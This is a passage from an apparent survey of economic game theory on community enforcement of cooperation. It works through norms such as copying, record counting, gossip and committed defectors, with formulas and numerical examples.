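The players' incentives limit how large φ can be. Take g = 3, ℓ = 1, δ = 0.99 and N = 100, and suppose at first that nobody forgives. A player who refuses once saves 1 and turns the receiver into a refuser. From then on the refusal passes around the community. In each period, the player has a 1 in 198 chance of suffering it as a receiver and a 1 in 198 chance of ending it by helping the person who carries it. The discounted number of extra refusers over all later periods is

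0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 197/198) = 66,

so the player can expect 66/198, or one third, of a refusal in return. A refusal costs 3, so the expected loss is 1, exactly what the player saved.

In general, Dilmé proves that an equilibrium of this type with any cooperation exists if and only if

N ≤ (g − ℓ)δ / (2ℓ(1 − δ)) + 1.

With these payoffs, the norm can hold in a community of at most 100 people. In a larger community, even a refusal that never fades is too unlikely to come back to the offender to deter deviation. At 100 people, the norm holds only if nobody forgives, so the expected deviation rate stays wherever a shock leaves it.

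A smaller community has the opposite problem. With 50 people and no forgiveness, an offender would expect half a refusal in return, at a cost of 1.5. People would then rather help than refuse, even after a partner had refused them. Nobody would pass refusals on, and the threat would disappear. Forgiveness brings the expected loss back down to 1. Solving Dilmé's equilibrium condition for the forgiveness probability gives

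φ = (g − ℓ) / (ℓ(N − 1)) − 2(1 − δ)/δ.

| Community size | Forgiveness probability φ | Periods until expected deviation halves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | never |
| 50 | 2.1% | 67 |
| 20 | 8.5% | 16 |
| 10 | 20% | 6.5 |

People may find it hard to forgive exactly 2.1% of the time. Dilmé suggests that a society could delegate forgiveness to a few people or groups, such as priests or charities, who help regardless of what has happened to them, while everyone else copies.

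### Why the shock has to linger

In *Helping Behavior in Large Societies*, Dilmé (2016) describes the equilibrium as a balance between the appeal of helping and the appeal of refusing. If helping is too attractive, people forgive every refusal and refusing has no consequences, but if refusing is too attractive, nobody helps. The rule keeps people exactly indifferent between the two after every history, whatever they believe about how many others are refusing. This removes a problem with Kandori's contagious strategy, under which someone who is refused help early on might prefer to keep helping so that refusals don't spread.

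The copying norm requires people to be much more patient than contagion does. Consider a version of Dilmé's model in which both partners act, like traders who each choose the quality of the good they hand over. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and for payoffs equivalent to g = l = 1 in the usual notation, the copying norm requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, which is 0.99 for 100 players and 0.999999 for a million. Contagion deters offences from δ = 0.89 for 100 players and 0.965 for a million, because it soon comes back to the offender even in a large society. Under copying, the offender has to wait for one particular defection to come back, and the average wait is proportional to N.

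Dilmé therefore studies large societies in which people also meet more often. Three quantities describe such a society:

- ρ is the discount rate per year.
- γ is the number of meetings a person has per year, divided by the size of the population.
- γ* = 2ℓρ/(g − ℓ) is the lowest meeting rate at which cooperation is possible.

If γ is above γ*, the expected deviation rate falls exponentially at the rate

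ρ(γ/γ* − 1) per year.

In a town of 1,000 people with g = 3, ℓ = 1 and a discount rate of 5% per year, γ* is 0.05, or about 50 meetings per person per year. At that level, a shock doesn't fade. With 100 meetings a year, half of it disappears in about 14 years, and with 500, in a year and a half. When people meet more often, punishment arrives sooner, so the community can end it sooner.

The same rate determines how much deviation remains when people make mistakes. Suppose receivers occasionally mistake help for a refusal, and let ε₁ be the probability of this per act of help, multiplied by the number of meetings per year. The expected deviation rate then settles at

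ε₁ℓ / ((g − ℓ)γ − 2ℓρ),

which equals ε₁ divided by twice the rate of decay. In the town with 500 meetings a year, if receivers misread one act of help in 10,000, then ε₁ is 0.05 and the stationary deviation rate is 5.6%. A very small error has a large effect here because each mistaken refusal stays in circulation for so long.

### Averages and single histories

The smooth decline is an average over many possible histories. Dilmé points out that one would-be refuser can lead to between 0 and 2ᵀ refusers after T periods. In a large society with very little forgiveness, each would-be refuser is about equally likely to lead to none or two in the next period, so the average stays at one. After ten periods, there is an 86% chance that nobody is refusing. In the other 14% of cases, there are about seven refusers on average, but there could be as many as 1,024.

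The difference matters most at the limit of 100 people, where nobody forgives. Suppose a shock leaves ten of them ready to refuse. The expected deviation rate then stays at 10% forever, but in any actual community, copying continues until everyone does the same thing. There is a 90% chance that everyone ends up helping and a 10% chance that everyone refuses for good. In a smaller community, people do forgive, so universal refusal cannot last. The expected deviation rate falls, and everyone eventually returns to helping with probability one.

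A large outbreak is possible but unlikely. Since the expected number of refusers never rises, the chance that one would-be refuser ever leads to m refusers at the same time is at most 1/m. In a community of 1,000, the chance that half the people ever refuse at once is therefore at most 0.2%. The corresponding chance under Ellison's norm with g = 1 was about 50%.

When both partners act, as in the trading version, deviation doesn't spread even by chance. Each trader copies their last partner's action, except when they occasionally forgive a defection, so the number of defectors can only stay the same or fall after the shock. With g = 3 and ℓ = 1 in Dilmé's notation, δ = 0.99 and 100 traders, traders forgive about 1% of defections and pass a defection on 100 times on average before one of them forgives it.

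The helping game is more volatile because a would-be refuser is the receiver half the time, and then drops out without getting to refuse. Punishment can survive only if it doubles the other half of the time. The trading version is steadier, but Dilmé proves that its construction requires a player's cost of cooperating to be the same whatever the partner does (g = l in the usual notation for the prisoner's dilemma).

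### Counting defections in an infinite population

With infinitely many players, the effects of an offence never reach the offender through chains of partners, so neither copying nor contagion can deter anyone. Players need information about their partners. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the counting rule described earlier, under which two partners cooperate only if each has fewer than K defections on record. A partner's good record isn't enough to make cooperation safe, because the partner also looks at the player's record.

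From here on, g and l have their usual meanings in the prisoner's dilemma. As in the earlier example with good and bad standing, γ is the probability that a player survives to the next period and ε is the probability of a clerical error, which here records cooperation as defection.

Let μ be the share of players with good records. A player with a good record avoids a new mark only by meeting another such player, which has probability μ, and escaping an error, which has probability 1 − ε. The probability of a new mark is therefore

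p = 1 − (1 − ε)μ.

Now let β be the probability that a player with a good record lives long enough to receive one more mark. In the next period, the player has received it with probability γp, or is still waiting with probability γ(1 − p). So β = γp + γ(1 − p)β, which gives

β(μ) = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

A newcomer needs K marks to reach a bad record and does so with probability β^K. Bad records are permanent, and a player who has just received one can expect to be around for as many periods as a newcomer. In a steady state, the share of players with bad records is therefore also β^K:

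μ = 1 − β(μ)^K.

This agrees with the condition that Clark and colleagues derive by setting the flow into each record equal to the flow out of it.

They work through an example with γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, so that players live for five periods on average. If K = 1, a single mark makes a record bad. The equation becomes 0.784μ² − μ + 0.2 = 0, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is μ = 0.248. Three quarters of the population have bad records, although nobody has broken the rule. If K = 2, the equation has three solutions:

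| Share with good records μ | Deviation rate 1 − μ² | Locally stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 2.9% | yes |
| 91.8% | 15.7% | no |
| 64.7% | 58.1% | yes |

The last column comes from the eigenvalue test for systems with several records, where the largest eigenvalues are 0.958, 1.026 and 0.921. So tolerating one mark makes a highly cooperative steady state possible but also creates a second stable state in which most actions are defections.

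### From where does the population converge?

The convergence theorem for this norm, which appears in Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, relies on monotonicity. If every player's record is at least as good today, then records will be at least as good tomorrow, because people with better records defect less and lead their partners to defect less. One distribution of records dominates another if, for every k below K, at least as many players have k marks or fewer. Clark and colleagues prove convergence in two cases:

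- If the starting distribution dominates the best steady state, the population converges to the best steady state.
- If the worst steady state dominates the starting distribution, the population converges to the worst steady state.

When K = 1, there is only one steady state and every starting point falls into one of the two cases, so the norm is globally stable in the strong sense. The same holds for larger K whenever the steady state is unique, because monotonicity keeps every path between the one that starts with only perfect records and the one that starts with only bad records.

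When there are several steady states, the theorem does not cover the case that matters most for recovery, in which a shock adds marks to players' records and moves the population below the best steady state but not below the worst. For K = 2, the best steady state has 88.0% of players with clean records and another 10.6% with one mark. The theorem guarantees a return to it only if the shock improves records, leaving at least 88.0% of players with clean records and at least 98.6% with no more than one mark.

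We can still follow particular shocks through the equations. Suppose a computer fault adds one mark to a randomly chosen fifth of all records. The deviation rate jumps from 2.9% to 7.0%, then rises to 8.9% over the next six periods before starting to fall. By the seventh period, the share with clean records and the share with at most one mark are both rising. Monotonicity implies that both will keep rising, so they converge to the best steady state, the only one above them. Recovery is slow, though. Near the best steady state, the remaining gap takes about 16 periods to halve, more than three average lifetimes.

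If the fault hits half of all records, the deviation rate first jumps to 13.0%, still below the 15.7% of the unstable steady state. But the share of players with clean records falls to 44%, and many more players are now one mark away from a bad record. The deviation rate reaches 21% after three periods and 25% after seven. By the eighth period both groups are shrinking, and the population ends up in the worst steady state, with a deviation rate of 58%.

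### Which payoffs support the counting norm

Following the rule has to be worthwhile for two kinds of player. A newcomer has the most marks to spare and is the most tempted to cheat a cooperative partner. The newcomer resists if

g < (1 − ε)(1 − μ)μ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

A player one mark short of a bad record has a different temptation. The rule tells this player to defect against a partner with a bad record, which costs the player their own good standing. The player may prefer to cooperate and accept the loss of l. To prevent this, l has to be large enough that

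γ(1 − ε)μ < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.2, l = 4 and K = 2, both conditions hold at all three steady states. Everyone strictly prefers to follow the rule in the good state, the bad state and the unstable state between them, so we can't tell from the incentives which one the population will reach.

As lives become long and errors rare, Clark and colleagues find that the norm can support cooperation if g < l/(1 + l), and cannot if g > l/(1 + l). The share of good records can then approach, but not exceed, l/(1 + l). If nearly everyone had a good record, keeping one would be so valuable that players close to the threshold would no longer punish. For l = 4, the upper limit is 80% good records, which means a deviation rate of at least 36% even without a shock. (The short lives in the example allow a better result.)

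These conditions apply in a steady state. A shock changes both the share of good records and the incentives, but the convergence theorem assumes that everyone keeps following the rule in the meantime. Clark and colleagues simulated one disturbance in which people can change their rule. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, almost 90% of players have good records under K = 5. They replaced 5% of the population with players who use K = 1, and let newcomers adopt each rule in proportion to its success. The K = 1 players earned more at first by defecting against cooperators, but their records soon deteriorated. They died out, and cooperation returned towards its old level.

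### How records heal

Under the counting norm, as in the example with good and bad standing, bad records disappear only when the players who have them are replaced. This limits the speed of recovery. If a shock gives a share b of the population bad records, a share of at least γᵗb still has them t periods later, however well everyone else behaves.

Rules that let players regain good standing while they are still playing can do better. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) describes an even-odd rule that uses the same count of defections. Players with even counts cooperate with each other. A player with an odd count defects against everyone, and anyone who meets such a player also defects. The odd player's defection makes their count even again, so the punishment lasts one period.

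The partner with the even count, who has only carried out the punishment, now has an odd count and takes over the bad standing. If two odd players meet, both become even. Without errors or turnover, the share x of odd players therefore follows

x(t+1) = x(t)(1 − x(t)).

The slope at zero is exactly 1, so the slope test is inconclusive, but the curvature makes x fall from every starting point. From 50%, x falls to 25%, 19%, 15% and 13%, then takes roughly 90 more periods to get below 1%. If everyone starts with an odd count, everyone defects once and then cooperates. The deviation rate, 1 − (1 − x)², never rises after the initial shock, so this norm is globally stable in the strong sense.

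With little noise and long lives, the even-odd rule is an equilibrium when g < 1 < l. A player who defects loses one period of cooperation, worth 1, which must exceed the gain g. A player who meets someone with an odd count could protect their own standing by cooperating, so the loss l from cooperating must exceed the 1 they would save. If errors occur with probability ε, the stationary share of odd players is roughly √ε, so one error in 10,000 keeps about 1% of players in bad standing and the deviation rate at about 2%.

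Clark and colleagues also explain why cooperation is harder to sustain when the temptation to defect is larger. The norm can deter a defection that gains g only if the offender loses g later meetings of mutual cooperation. In each of those meetings, the partner defects too and receives a mark. For that mark to deter, the partner must in turn lose g cooperative meetings. One defection leads to g more, then g², and so on. If g is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − g) defections. If g is 1 or more, defections snowball, and no steady state with cooperation exists.

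The chain can break if some players have records at which they cooperate with everyone, even partners who defect. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. They can exist in equilibrium only if l > g + g², so a game with g = 1.5 needs an l above 3.75.

They compare their equilibria with what Kandori called globally stable, because the overall level of cooperation never falls over time. This holds for a population already in the steady state, but it does not establish whether a population returns after leaving it. Clark and colleagues warn that other strategies may not share the convergence properties of trigger strategies such as the counting norm. The even-odd rule is simple enough to check directly.

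Recording what the partner did as well removes the cause of the chain. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, show that the system can then recognise a justified defection and leave the punisher's standing unchanged, as Kandori's labels do. Players in bad standing can then regain good standing, and that prospect gives them a reason to accept their punishment.

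### If people can erase their records

All these norms require bad marks to stay on a player's record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) examines what happens when players can delete them, as some restaurants do by bribing customers to remove bad reviews. After each period, a player decides whether to disclose or erase the signal about their latest action. Partners see the disclosed signals but not how many times the player has played.

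Under the counting norm, everyone would erase every defection and keep a clean record forever. Pei proves more generally that, in every equilibrium, players who live long enough almost always defect. Since players can always keep the record they already have, their prospects never get worse. Only the hope of a better record can persuade them to cooperate. There is a limit to how often their prospects can improve enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because players with the best available prospects have nothing more to gain from it.

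Some cooperation is possible if players' lives are neither too short nor too long. In Pei's equilibrium, players who have never cooperated are juniors, and those who have cooperated at least once are seniors. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, because cooperating makes them seniors. Seniors defect against everyone, so each player cooperates at most once.

Each player therefore cooperates at most once in a lifetime. At most 20% of actions are cooperative if players live for five periods on average, and at most 1% if they live for 100. With longer lives there are also too many seniors and too few juniors to serve them, so becoming a senior is no longer worthwhile and the equilibrium disappears. Turnover still brings in people with empty records, but here they provide all the cooperation instead of making up for past mistakes.

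The counting norm requires g to be well below l, but the junior-senior equilibrium requires g > l, so that people are more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. Pei shows that if g ≤ l, no cooperation survives in equilibria that are robust to small private differences in payoffs. Erasable records therefore rule out robust cooperation in the games where the counting norm works. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) had already found in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that erasing records makes cooperation impossible in any equilibrium with strict incentives.

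### When people disagree about reputations

In the cases so far, everyone who looks up a record sees the same thing. In many communities, though, people form their own opinions, and a shock may be a single disagreement, in which one person thinks badly of someone everyone else respects. Whether the disagreement dies out depends on how people judge those who deal with the disputed person.

In a helping game, people help those they think are good and refuse to help those they think are bad. Under a strict norm called stern judging, observers approve of someone who helps a good person or refuses a bad one, and disapprove of someone who does the opposite. If Ann wrongly thinks Bob is bad and sees Carol help him, she concludes that Carol is bad too. If Ann herself refuses to help Bob, everyone else disapproves of her.

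A simple calculation shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Let b be the share of opinions that are bad, and assume that different people's opinions are independent, everyone acts once per round, and no new errors occur. Under stern judging, an observer condemns a helper whenever exactly one of the two thinks the receiver is bad. This has probability 2b(1 − b), so

b(next round) = 2b(1 − b).

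The share of bad opinions at first doubles every round. Starting from 1%, it reaches 24% after five rounds and almost 50% after eight, and it stays there. Half of all requests for help are then refused, and a person's reputation no longer gives any information about them.

A more lenient norm, simple standing, always approves of helping and condemns only those who refuse to help a good person. An observer therefore condemns a donor only if the donor thinks the receiver is bad and the observer thinks the receiver is good. This happens with probability b(1 − b), which gives the same equation as for the even-odd rule. The share of bad opinions never rises above its initial level, but it falls slowly. Starting from 10%, it drops to about 5% after ten rounds and 1% after ninety.

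*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) also reports that two strict norms, stern judging and the related norm judging, fail to sustain cooperation once people disagree. Both belong to the "leading eight", a group of norms that support full cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies when reputations are public. The paper analyses this group near the state in which everybody is good, so it tests local stability and does not show what happens after large shocks.

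Public agreement is a strong assumption, and results that rely on it don't settle whether a disagreement will fade. In 2025, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* gave conditions under which cooperative norms resist invasion despite errors, for communities whose members all agree on reputations. A norm can meet those conditions and still break down through private disagreements, as stern judging does.

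Clark and colleagues argue that differing assessments would change little in their model if partners told each other their assessments before acting. A player who knew that their partner had a low opinion of them would expect the partner to defect and could respond accordingly. This would coordinate the two partners, although third parties might still disagree about them.

Group size also affects recovery. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), when people interact in pairs, a given way of judging and acting leads to the same long-run level of good reputations from any starting level. In larger groups, the paper finds that cooperation rests on the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt", so members withhold help if even one of them is bad. There can then be two stable levels of good reputations, with a tipping point between them.

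Larger groups create this second level because people with bad reputations find it hard to improve them when good reputations are rare. If 30% of the population has a good reputation, a person in a group of five has less than a 1% chance that all four others do. Errors in acting and judging can push the community past the tipping point. The two levels also produce hysteresis, meaning that returning the error rate to its old value doesn't necessarily restore the old level of good reputations.

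## What happens when errors never stop or some people always defect?

After a single shock, a population has as long as it needs to recover, but in a large community mistakes keep happening, and the next may come before people have recovered from the last. Some people may also defect every time, whatever the norm prescribes. Norms that withstand scattered mistakes often fail when a few people never cooperate.

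### Ellison's norm with occasional mistakes

Under Kandori's contagious strategy, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently, so any positive error rate eventually does so. Ellison's norm, which includes amnesties, can withstand rare errors if the community makes punishments slightly longer than deterrence requires.

Min states that if each player must play D with probability at least ε after every history, the adjusted norm is still a sequential equilibrium as long as ε is below some positive limit. The average payoff also approaches 1 if we first let δ go to 1 and then let ε go to 0.

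The order of these two limits matters. Under endless contagion, 100 players who each err 0.1% of the time can expect the first mistake after about ten periods. If we hold the players' patience δ fixed and make errors rarer, the payoff approaches 1 because the collapse moves into a future that players hardly care about, though cooperation still eventually ends. If we instead hold the error rate ε fixed and make players more patient, the payoff goes to 0 because very patient players care almost entirely about the long run. Ellison takes the limits in this more demanding order, and under his norm the payoff still approaches 1 as errors become rarer. Wolitzky explains that this works because the expected wait for an amnesty stays finite as δ goes to 1. Each mistake therefore disrupts cooperation for a limited number of periods on average, and rare mistakes lower the payoff only slightly.

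The result holds for a fixed number of players. Wolitzky notes that it no longer applies if the population grows while the expected number of errors per period stays the same, let alone if each person's error rate stays the same.

### Either cooperating or collapsed

Population size matters so much because the more players there are, the more often at least one of them errs. With 100 players and an error rate of 0.1%, at least one player errs in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of periods. Suppose each error makes everyone defect for the next ten periods. Cooperation then lasts about 10.5 periods on average before the next collapse, so everyone defects for 10/20.5, or 49%, of the time.

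| Players | Periods with at least one error | Time spent collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

A group of 100 players would avoid collapse 99% of the time only if each player erred no more than about once in 100,000 periods. With a million players, the limit would be about once in a billion periods.

This example simplifies by assuming that defection takes over at once, that every collapse lasts exactly ten periods, and that errors during a collapse have no effect. If each of those errors restarted the ten-period count, the group of 100 players would spend 63% of the time in collapse.

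The deviation rate among the 100 players is close to zero while they cooperate and 100% during a collapse, so it is never near its long-run average of about 49%.

The pattern is the same when contagion is gradual, though the numbers differ. In Ellison's norm with 100 very patient players and g = 1, each period has an 11% chance of an amnesty. If players keep following the norm and err 0.1% of the time, the deviation rate averages about 24%, but it is between 15% and 35% in only about 6% of periods.

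If errors never stop, players might not keep following the norm. Even someone who behaves perfectly will probably be caught up before long in a collapse of cooperation that someone else set off, so good behaviour protects less future cooperation than it would without errors. The community would have to lengthen the punishments to restore the deterrent, and cooperation would then be suspended for even more of the time.

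### A contagious norm that tolerates failures

Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied communities in which partnerships often fail even when both partners cooperate. Their model has a continuum of players, each of whom survives to the next period with probability γ. A match succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. Before playing, people see whether their partner's past matches succeeded or failed, but not who cooperated or defected in them.

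Everyone starts as a cooperator. Two cooperators cooperate with each other, and every other pair defects. When a cooperator's match fails, that player becomes a defector for life with a small probability φ. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest thinking of φ as the chance that a failure becomes a dispute that people remember.

Let μ be the share of cooperators. A match ends in mutual cooperation with probability μ², which is also the average payoff. Two conditions determine μ:

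- **Deterrence.** Defecting on a cooperator gains g and makes failure certain, when it would otherwise have had probability 1 − p. The expected future loss must cover the gain, so pφμ²γ/(1 − γ) ≥ g.
- **Balance.** New cooperators must replace those who become defectors, so (1 − γ)(1 − μ) = γφμ(1 − pμ).

The community does best with the smallest φ that deters defection. Substituting it into the balance condition gives μ² − (1 + g)μ + g/p = 0, and the larger solution is

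μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p].

If p < 4g/(1 + g)², there is no solution and no cooperation. There is also no cooperation if g > 1, however reliable honest partnerships are.

Two fixed partners can use a similar rule, in which a failure sometimes ends their cooperation permanently. Their highest average payoff is 1 − g(1 − p)/p, or zero if that is negative. The table compares the two arrangements for g = 0.2.

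| Chance that an honest match succeeds | Community payoff | Community deviation rate | Fixed partners' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.87 | 13% | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 42% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 0.80 |

The community always does worse than fixed partners, and the gap widens as failures become more common. Fixed partners stop cooperating only after a failure of their own, whereas a cooperator in a community also records a failure after meeting a defector, and so may become a defector because of a failure that happened to someone else. At p = 5/9 the best deviation rate is 64%, and at any lower p cooperation disappears.

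Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better suited to low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job, provided that dealing with many people has some advantage of its own. The conclusion assumes that as stakes rise, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. They call this assumption standard but know of no direct evidence for it.

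Defection is contagious under this norm, but the excess of defectors after a shock starts shrinking at once. For a given φ, next period's share of cooperators increases with this period's and has only one stationary value. By the argument for increasing functions in the section on local and global stability, the population reaches that value from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.8 and g = 0.2, φ is only 0.3%, so a defector turns about 0.27 cooperators into defectors over an average lifetime, and the excess of defectors halves in about 80 periods. Errors keep occurring, but the deviation rate stays near 13% instead of swinging between cooperation and collapse.

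For γ close enough to 1, no other coordination-proof equilibrium does better. An equilibrium is coordination-proof if two partners never play their match one way when another self-enforcing way would be better for both. Without this requirement, if g is small, the community could match the fixed partners' payoff by having defectors defect only against each other and cooperate with everyone else. The requirement rules this out because two defectors who met would both prefer to cooperate, and if they could agree to do so, being a defector would carry no penalty.

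Letting people refuse to deal with a defector also helps, because a refusal doesn't count as a failure. The highest community payoff is then the square of the fixed partners' payoff. When p = 0.8, this is 0.90 instead of 0.87.

### One person who always defects

Ellison recognised that a single "crazy" player who always defected would undo his result. An amnesty wipes out the effects of a mistake, but a committed defector starts a new contagion in the next period. If everyone else kept following Ellison's norm in the example with 100 players, the average deviation rate would be about 49%, even without any other errors.

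Players would also have less reason to follow the norm. Each additional punisher does less harm than the one before, so a player who knows that punishment is always spreading has less to lose by defecting.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that in a large anonymous population no norm can make allowances for a few committed defectors if people are unsure how many there are. In the simplest case, each player is independently a committed defector with some fixed probability.

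Suppose a rational player imitates a committed defector from the start. If there are n committed defectors, everyone else sees exactly what they would see if there were n + 1. In a population of 10,000 where each player is a committed defector with probability 1%, there are exactly 100 committed defectors about 4% of the time, and 101 almost as often. Suppose the community stops cooperating once it detects more than 100 defectors. The imitator then affects whether the community cooperates only if there are exactly 100 committed defectors, so about 96% of the time the imitation makes no difference to that. Meanwhile, the imitator gains from defecting in every match with a cooperator.

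Let Δ measure how much one extra defector changes the probabilities of the possible total numbers of defectors. If players' types are independent, Δ is roughly the probability of the most likely total. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a rational player who imitates someone who always defects loses at most Δ, with stage payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Since D always earns more than C in the current match, rational players can cooperate only rarely when Δ is small. With g = l = 1, they can cooperate in at most a share of about 4Δ of all periods, with earlier periods weighted more heavily.

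| Players, 1% committed on average | Δ | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The bound doesn't depend on δ, so more patience cannot help. It holds even if everyone sees every past action, as long as players don't know whom they are facing when they act. But it requires uncertainty about the number of committed defectors. If everyone knew the number was even, for instance, one player imitating a committed defector would make the number appear odd, and the community might be able to detect that.

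### Recognising partners is not enough

If players recognise one another, committed defectors need not spoil cooperation among everyone else. Each pair can treat its meetings as a separate game, in which both cooperate until one of them defects. A committed defector then loses each victim's cooperation without affecting other pairs.

Two particular people rarely meet in a large population. A player who cheats one partner therefore loses an expected δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)] in later cooperation, where N is the number of players. With δ = 0.99, this loss is 1 in a community of 100 but only 0.01 in a town of 10,000. The threat of losing later cooperation deters cheating only if (1 − δ)N is small enough. This quantity is the population size divided by 1/(1 − δ), the number of periods that players effectively care about.

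When (1 − δ)N is large, strangers have to punish defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, proved that punishment by strangers also fails if people learn only from what their own partners do. They again assume that each player has a small independent probability of being a committed defector. Along any sequence of these games in which (1 − δ)N goes to infinity, the average payoff goes to zero in every Nash equilibrium.

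Their proof measures how much one person's conduct can influence what others remember. If N people decide a yes-or-no question by majority rule, one vote decides the outcome with a probability of about 1/√N, or 1% for 10,000 voters. If the voters split into k groups that each decide a separate question, the probability rises to about √(k/N), and no other voting rule does much better on average. For everyone's conduct to matter, k must therefore be roughly proportional to N.

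In each period of the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's action shows only whether that partner cooperated. Players therefore need on the order of N periods to learn enough about N people, and by then punishment comes too late to deter anyone. Wolitzky adds that a fixed number of extra signals per period would not change this conclusion. But seeing what the next partner did recently can help, because the information is about the person the player is about to face.

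### Gossip

People can convey much more by talking than by acting. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a norm in which everyone keeps a blacklist of people they believe have defected against a rational player. Partners share their lists before they act, and each cooperates unless the other is on the list.

Gossip spreads news of an offence about as fast as contagion would, but it also identifies the offender, while contagion reveals only that somebody defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that identifying offenders makes cooperation possible whenever (1 − δ) log N is small enough. If 1% of people always defect, they end up on everyone's list of offenders, and the deviation rate settles at about 2%, made up of the committed defectors and the people who meet them.

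Players must be able to send messages that label each member of a substantial fraction of the population as good or bad, so naming a few notorious cheats is not enough when (1 − δ)N is very large.

The blacklist norm is only an approximate equilibrium. People who punish a rational offender end up on the list themselves, though the community can fix this by listing only those who defect against a cooperator. A more serious problem arises if a player comes to believe that nearly everyone is a committed defector. That player would rather defect, because the few remaining cooperators would hardly ever meet. Others may then defect because they fear that their partners hold this belief, and cooperation can break down. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, in which people cooperate only after learning that enough of the population is rational, and excuse players who failed to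 learn this. Its strategies are much more complicated, and a real community seems unlikely to follow them.

Committed defectors are assumed to be selfish, not malicious. They may lie to obtain cooperation, but they do not spread false accusations just to do damage. The simple blacklist also has no way to remove a name. If rational players made mistakes 0.1% of the time and nobody left the population, half of them would be on the list after about 700 periods. A community that faces both mistakes and committed defectors therefore needs some form of forgiveness as well.

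Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, had earlier studied gossip in a market where buyers watch some of their neighbours' purchases and warn each other about bad sellers. Because buyers punish only the sellers who cheated, one "insane" seller cannot ruin trade for the rest. As the market grows, the fraction of it that each buyer needs to watch shrinks. But if gathering information is costly and the market is large, some sellers must supply poor quality in any equilibrium with trade. If all sellers were honest, buyers would have no reason to pay for information and sellers could then cheat safely, so a deviation rate of zero cannot be stationary.

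*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that a norm can withstand committed defectors in a large population only if the community can push a defector's payoff below the population average. Suppose people decide whether to contribute to a public good and can send each other money at a small transaction cost. Rewarding contributors is not enough, because a person who neither contributes nor pays anyone still enjoys the public good and does better than average, so rational people will do the same. Cooperation becomes possible if the community can fine non-contributors.

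### Which games allow cooperation when people see past actions?

In Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation*, each player sees k of their partner's past actions, drawn at random, before a match. Most people in the infinite population maximise their long-run payoff, but a small share follow fixed strategies, some of which involve random choices.

The result depends on whether players gain more by defecting against a cooperator (g) or against a defector (l). If g > l, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives as the share of committed players goes to zero. If g < l and players see at least two of their partner's past actions, full cooperation is possible. In that equilibrium, players cooperate if they see no defections, defect with average probability q if they see exactly one, and defect if they see two or more.

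A rough calculation shows why l matters. Each action appears in k later samples on average, so someone who rarely defects provokes about kq defections by later partners for each defection of their own. Each of these lowers their payoff by 1 + l, so the total loss is about kq(1 + l). Players will cooperate after seeing a clean sample only if this loss exceeds g, the gain from defecting on a near-certain cooperator. A partner whose sample shows one defection is more likely to defect, which moves the gain from defecting against them from g towards l. Players can then be willing to punish only if l is larger than g. If g > l, they would rather defect against partners with clean samples and cooperate with those whose samples show a defection, which rewards defectors.

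The calculation also shows that small shocks die out. In the cooperative equilibrium, kq(1 + l) is below l, so kq is below 1 and each defection leads to fewer than one further defection on average.

Committed players help here because their presence makes a past defection a sign that the partner may be someone who often defects, which gives others a reason to defect as well. Without committed players, people might learn nothing from a past defection about what a partner will do next. Committed players also break Takahashi's norm, which required everyone to remain exactly indifferent. Once a bad score suggests a committed defector, players have a strict preference about what to do.

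Heller and Mohlin also varied what players see:

| What players see of a partner's past matches | When full cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| One of the partner's actions | g < l and g ≤ 1 |
| Two or more of the partner's actions | g < l |
| Whether both sides cooperated, in two or more matches | g < (1 + l)/2 |
| Both sides' actions, in two or more matches | g < (1 + l)/2 |
| The partner's actions against cooperators only | any positive g and l |

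If players see only whether a past match went well, a defection damages both partners' reputations. To deter defection, each defection must provoke at least g/(1 + l) later defections against the offender, and the innocent partner suffers about as many. So if g/(1 + l) is above one half, each defection leads to more than one other, and defection spreads until nearly everyone defects. Hiding what people did to defectors prevents this in every prisoner's dilemma, because punishers no longer damage their own reputations.

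Part of this result depends on assuming that players respond only to what they see of their current partner. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin can rule out full cooperation when g > l, but not partial cooperation.

The rule that counts defections has the same weakness, because it also gives punishers a mark. In the earlier example with K = 2 and an average lifespan of five periods, the cooperative steady state disappears if more than about 0.6% of people always defect. Honest players collect so many marks from punishing them that most end up with bad records too.

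### How much can gradual forgiveness absorb?

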